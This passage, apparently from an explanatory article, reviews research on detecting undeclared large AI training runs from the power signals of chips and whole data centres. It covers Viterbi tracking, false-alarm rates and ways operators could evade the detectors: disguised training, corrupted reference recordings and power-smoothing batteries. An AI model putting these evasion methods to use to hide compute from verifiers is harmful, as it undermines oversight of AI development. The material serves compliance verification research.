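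That false-alarm rate is less certain than it sounds, because the chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours. There were only 28 minutes of active inference, and although the monitor raised no alarms in that time, that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, each with its own probe.

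The tests were also fairly easy. Kimpson used a single model of 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and didn't tune the disguises to defeat the detector. Kimpson also left out the disguise that the earlier studies had the most trouble with.

The detector depends on reference recordings of declared work. It learns what declared work looks like from one part of these recordings, and another part is used to set how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. Kimpson set this threshold so that 5% of the second part would exceed it.

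If the reference leaves out some declared work, the failure is usually obvious. When idle time was missing from both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of honest idle time. A reference that contains hidden training can fail silently, because the detector treats training as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute second part cut detection of the hardest hidden run from 100% to zero, and the monitor raised no extra alarms on honest work that might have warned the verifier.

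Carelessness can have the same effect. The monitor missed all 188 episodes when the second part of the reference included idle time but the first did not.

A verifier can test for such failures by running some known training to see whether the alarm goes off. Ordinary training would have exposed the careless version, which flagged only 0.17% of it, but not the corrupted one, which flagged over 99% of it and still missed the hardest hidden run. The test run therefore has to resemble the training that an operator might hide. Inspectors would also need to supervise the reference recording and repeat it on several days, because with a short reference from one session, the alarm wrongly flagged 29% of decode from other days.

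Kimpson's recordings also suggest that training a classifier on disguised runs can make it flag more honest work. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data, once with disguised runs and once without. The version trained without them missed the hardest hidden run entirely and wrongly flagged 2.4% of honest prefill as training. The version trained with them caught that run but flagged all of the honest prefill. Kimpson's copy was 91% accurate on the original data, against 97% for the original classifier, so differences in equipment may explain part of this result. Still, a high detection rate is weak evidence that a classifier works unless the same classifier has also been tested on a wide range of honest work.

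### Following a drifting rhythm

Fitting a probe to every chip in a large cluster would be a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore tried to detect training from the power supplied to a whole building. They had no measurements from a real building, so they simulated the power. In their simulation, one job, either training or inference, accounts for 90% of the peak AI load. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs run beside it in both cases.

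The rhythm of a real training run drifts, which makes it harder to detect than a perfectly regular one. Each iteration lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for seconds to hours. In the simulations, a test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

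The researchers' solution comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where the signal also changes pitch. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. Cut the readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that piece.
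3. Choose one frequency in each piece to form a path through the five minutes, and find the path with the highest score.

The score rewards strong swings and penalises jumps:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of pieces

Suppose training produces a swing 20 times stronger than the median, which is a contrast of about 3. If the rhythm shifts to the next frequency, a path that follows it gains 3 minus a penalty of 1, while a path that stays put gains almost nothing. The best path therefore follows the rhythm. During inference, the strongest frequency moves about at random. Following it across eight steps would incur a penalty of 8 and gain perhaps 2, so no path scores well for long.

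There are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to try. The detector, called the Viterbi tracker, uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best one quickly. The algorithm works through the pieces in order and keeps only the best path so far to each frequency.

With the alarm level set for 1% false alarms, the tracker caught every run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of runs whose rhythm wandered by 1.5. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would cancel out a rhythm of one cycle per second, and in the simulations it cut detection to about a third. An electricity meter that reports a total every few minutes would be useless for this. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes before sampling. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4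 readings a second.

Most ordinary data centres may not resemble the simulated one, where the hidden run uses most of the power. An operator could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year with about 8,000 of the 100,000 H100s, and the run would cause only a small part of the building's power swings. The researchers reduced the hidden run's share of the power to as little as 20%, and the tracker raised an alarm every time. But they gave the freed power to the smaller training jobs, whose rhythms may have helped to trigger the alarm. To detect a run on 8% of the chips, a verifier might need meters on separate rows or racks.

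### What a disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker against eight disguises at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. In 43 of the combinations, it caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. One kind of disguise worked much better than the rest, and its strongest form hid 73% of windows.

But a large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine evidence from many windows. The researchers compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without the dominant training run. The verifier multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p), where p is the share of simulated windows that scored at least as high. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with p = 1 halves it. The verifier raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1,000, which would take five windows in a row at p = 0.01. If the errors in different windows are independent, this rule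 keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest operator below about 0.1%, however long the verifier watches.

Used this way, the tracker detected 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching longer would not catch many more, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the running total showed no tendency to grow, and this test might never detect those.

The disguise made the model learn less from each token, though it didn't slow the chips down. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a 30-million-parameter language model. With the strongest form of the disguise, the model needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. With another form, which hid 55% of windows, it needed 267% more.

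| Sensor | Detection of the most effective disguises | Compute or chip time needed, compared with open training |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 43% for the hardest | Not reported |
| Coil on the supply cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 48% to 88% for the hardest, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 1.4 to 3.3 times, across all four disguises |
| Simulated building meter, strongest form (Kimpson and colleagues) | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day | 1.9 times |
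| Simulated building meter, another form (Kimpson and colleagues) | 45% of five-minute windows; all runs within six hours | 3.7 times |

If these slowdowns applied to a large run, 100,000 H100s would take 56 days to perform 10^26 FLOP with the strongest form and 107 days with the other, instead of 29. The operator would also have to explain far more chip-hours, so compute accounting would be more likely to expose a disguised run.

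The overhead at that scale is very uncertain, though. The test model was thousands of times smaller than a leading one, and a standard formula had predicted an overhead of 163% for a disguise that was measured at 267%. When the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit the strongest disguise, its overhead fell from 93% to 81%, and an operator with more time might find a disguise with less. A company that trained at half speed would probably lose its lead over rivals that comply, but a government might accept the delay.

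### Honest work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular rhythm in the power supply, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that swing like training but don't produce a trained model, and tested three other classifiers on them.

| Simulated load | Flagged as training |
|---|---|
| Full training cycle that discards every update | 100% |
| Forward and backward passes without an update | 97% to 100% |
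| Repeating calculation unrelated to AI | 100% |
| Power controller that switches up and down | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive in regular waves | 100% |

Nobody trying to hide would run the first of these, but an honest operator could produce the last three. For example, an operator that processes a large batch of documents overnight may repeat the same forward pass at regular intervals. On a real A100, the researchers found that the chip's power management caused a swing at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied.

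More frequent readings don't solve this, because two loads with the same power pattern produce the same readings on any meter. Kimpson's single-chip detector also flagged training that discarded its updates, and its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm from any of these sensors is therefore a reason to inspect the site rather than proof of a breach, much like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. The verifier could keep a list of known sources of rhythmic signals in each building, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments.

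Equipment that smooths the power supply could hide signs of training from the meter. Data centres and grid operators already want to reduce the power swings that training causes. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could remove these regular swings from the readings, even if the owner installed it only to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to put a meter on the chips' side of the battery or on the battery itself.

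### One real chip and a simulated building

The laboratory studies measured real hardware, so they show that training leaves a pattern a sensor can detect and that the disguises can run on a chip. But the researchers chose the honest workloads, and their false-alarm rates apply only to workloads of that kind. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover prefill but not decode, and Kimpson's cover one small model. A commercial service runs many models for users whose demands change through the day.

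Experiments with one chip also can't confirm that a building's meter could recognise training, because the large swings in power come from many chips exchanging results. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single A100 drew about 370 watts, and that the rhythm of training changed this by only a few watts.

Simulation can cover a whole building and far more time than a laboratory test could. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 days without the dominant training run and found three false alarms. This shows that their method of combining windows works as intended if real power draw behaves like their model. But the result can't be used to predict how often the tracker would falsely flag a real data centre, because the researchers set the 1% false-alarm rate for single windows themselves, using simulated inference.

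The training half of the simulation has better support than the inference half. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, although they couldn't check it against data from whole facilities, which operators keep private. They offered no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own from what is known about how servers schedule requests. They haven't compared it with real measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the tracker will raise more false alarms.

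The researchers plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment. Even with good measurements, a verifier would have to set the alarm level separately for each building, using recordings known to contain no hidden training. An operator who trained during those recordings could raise the alarm level, as in Kimpson's experiments on one chip.
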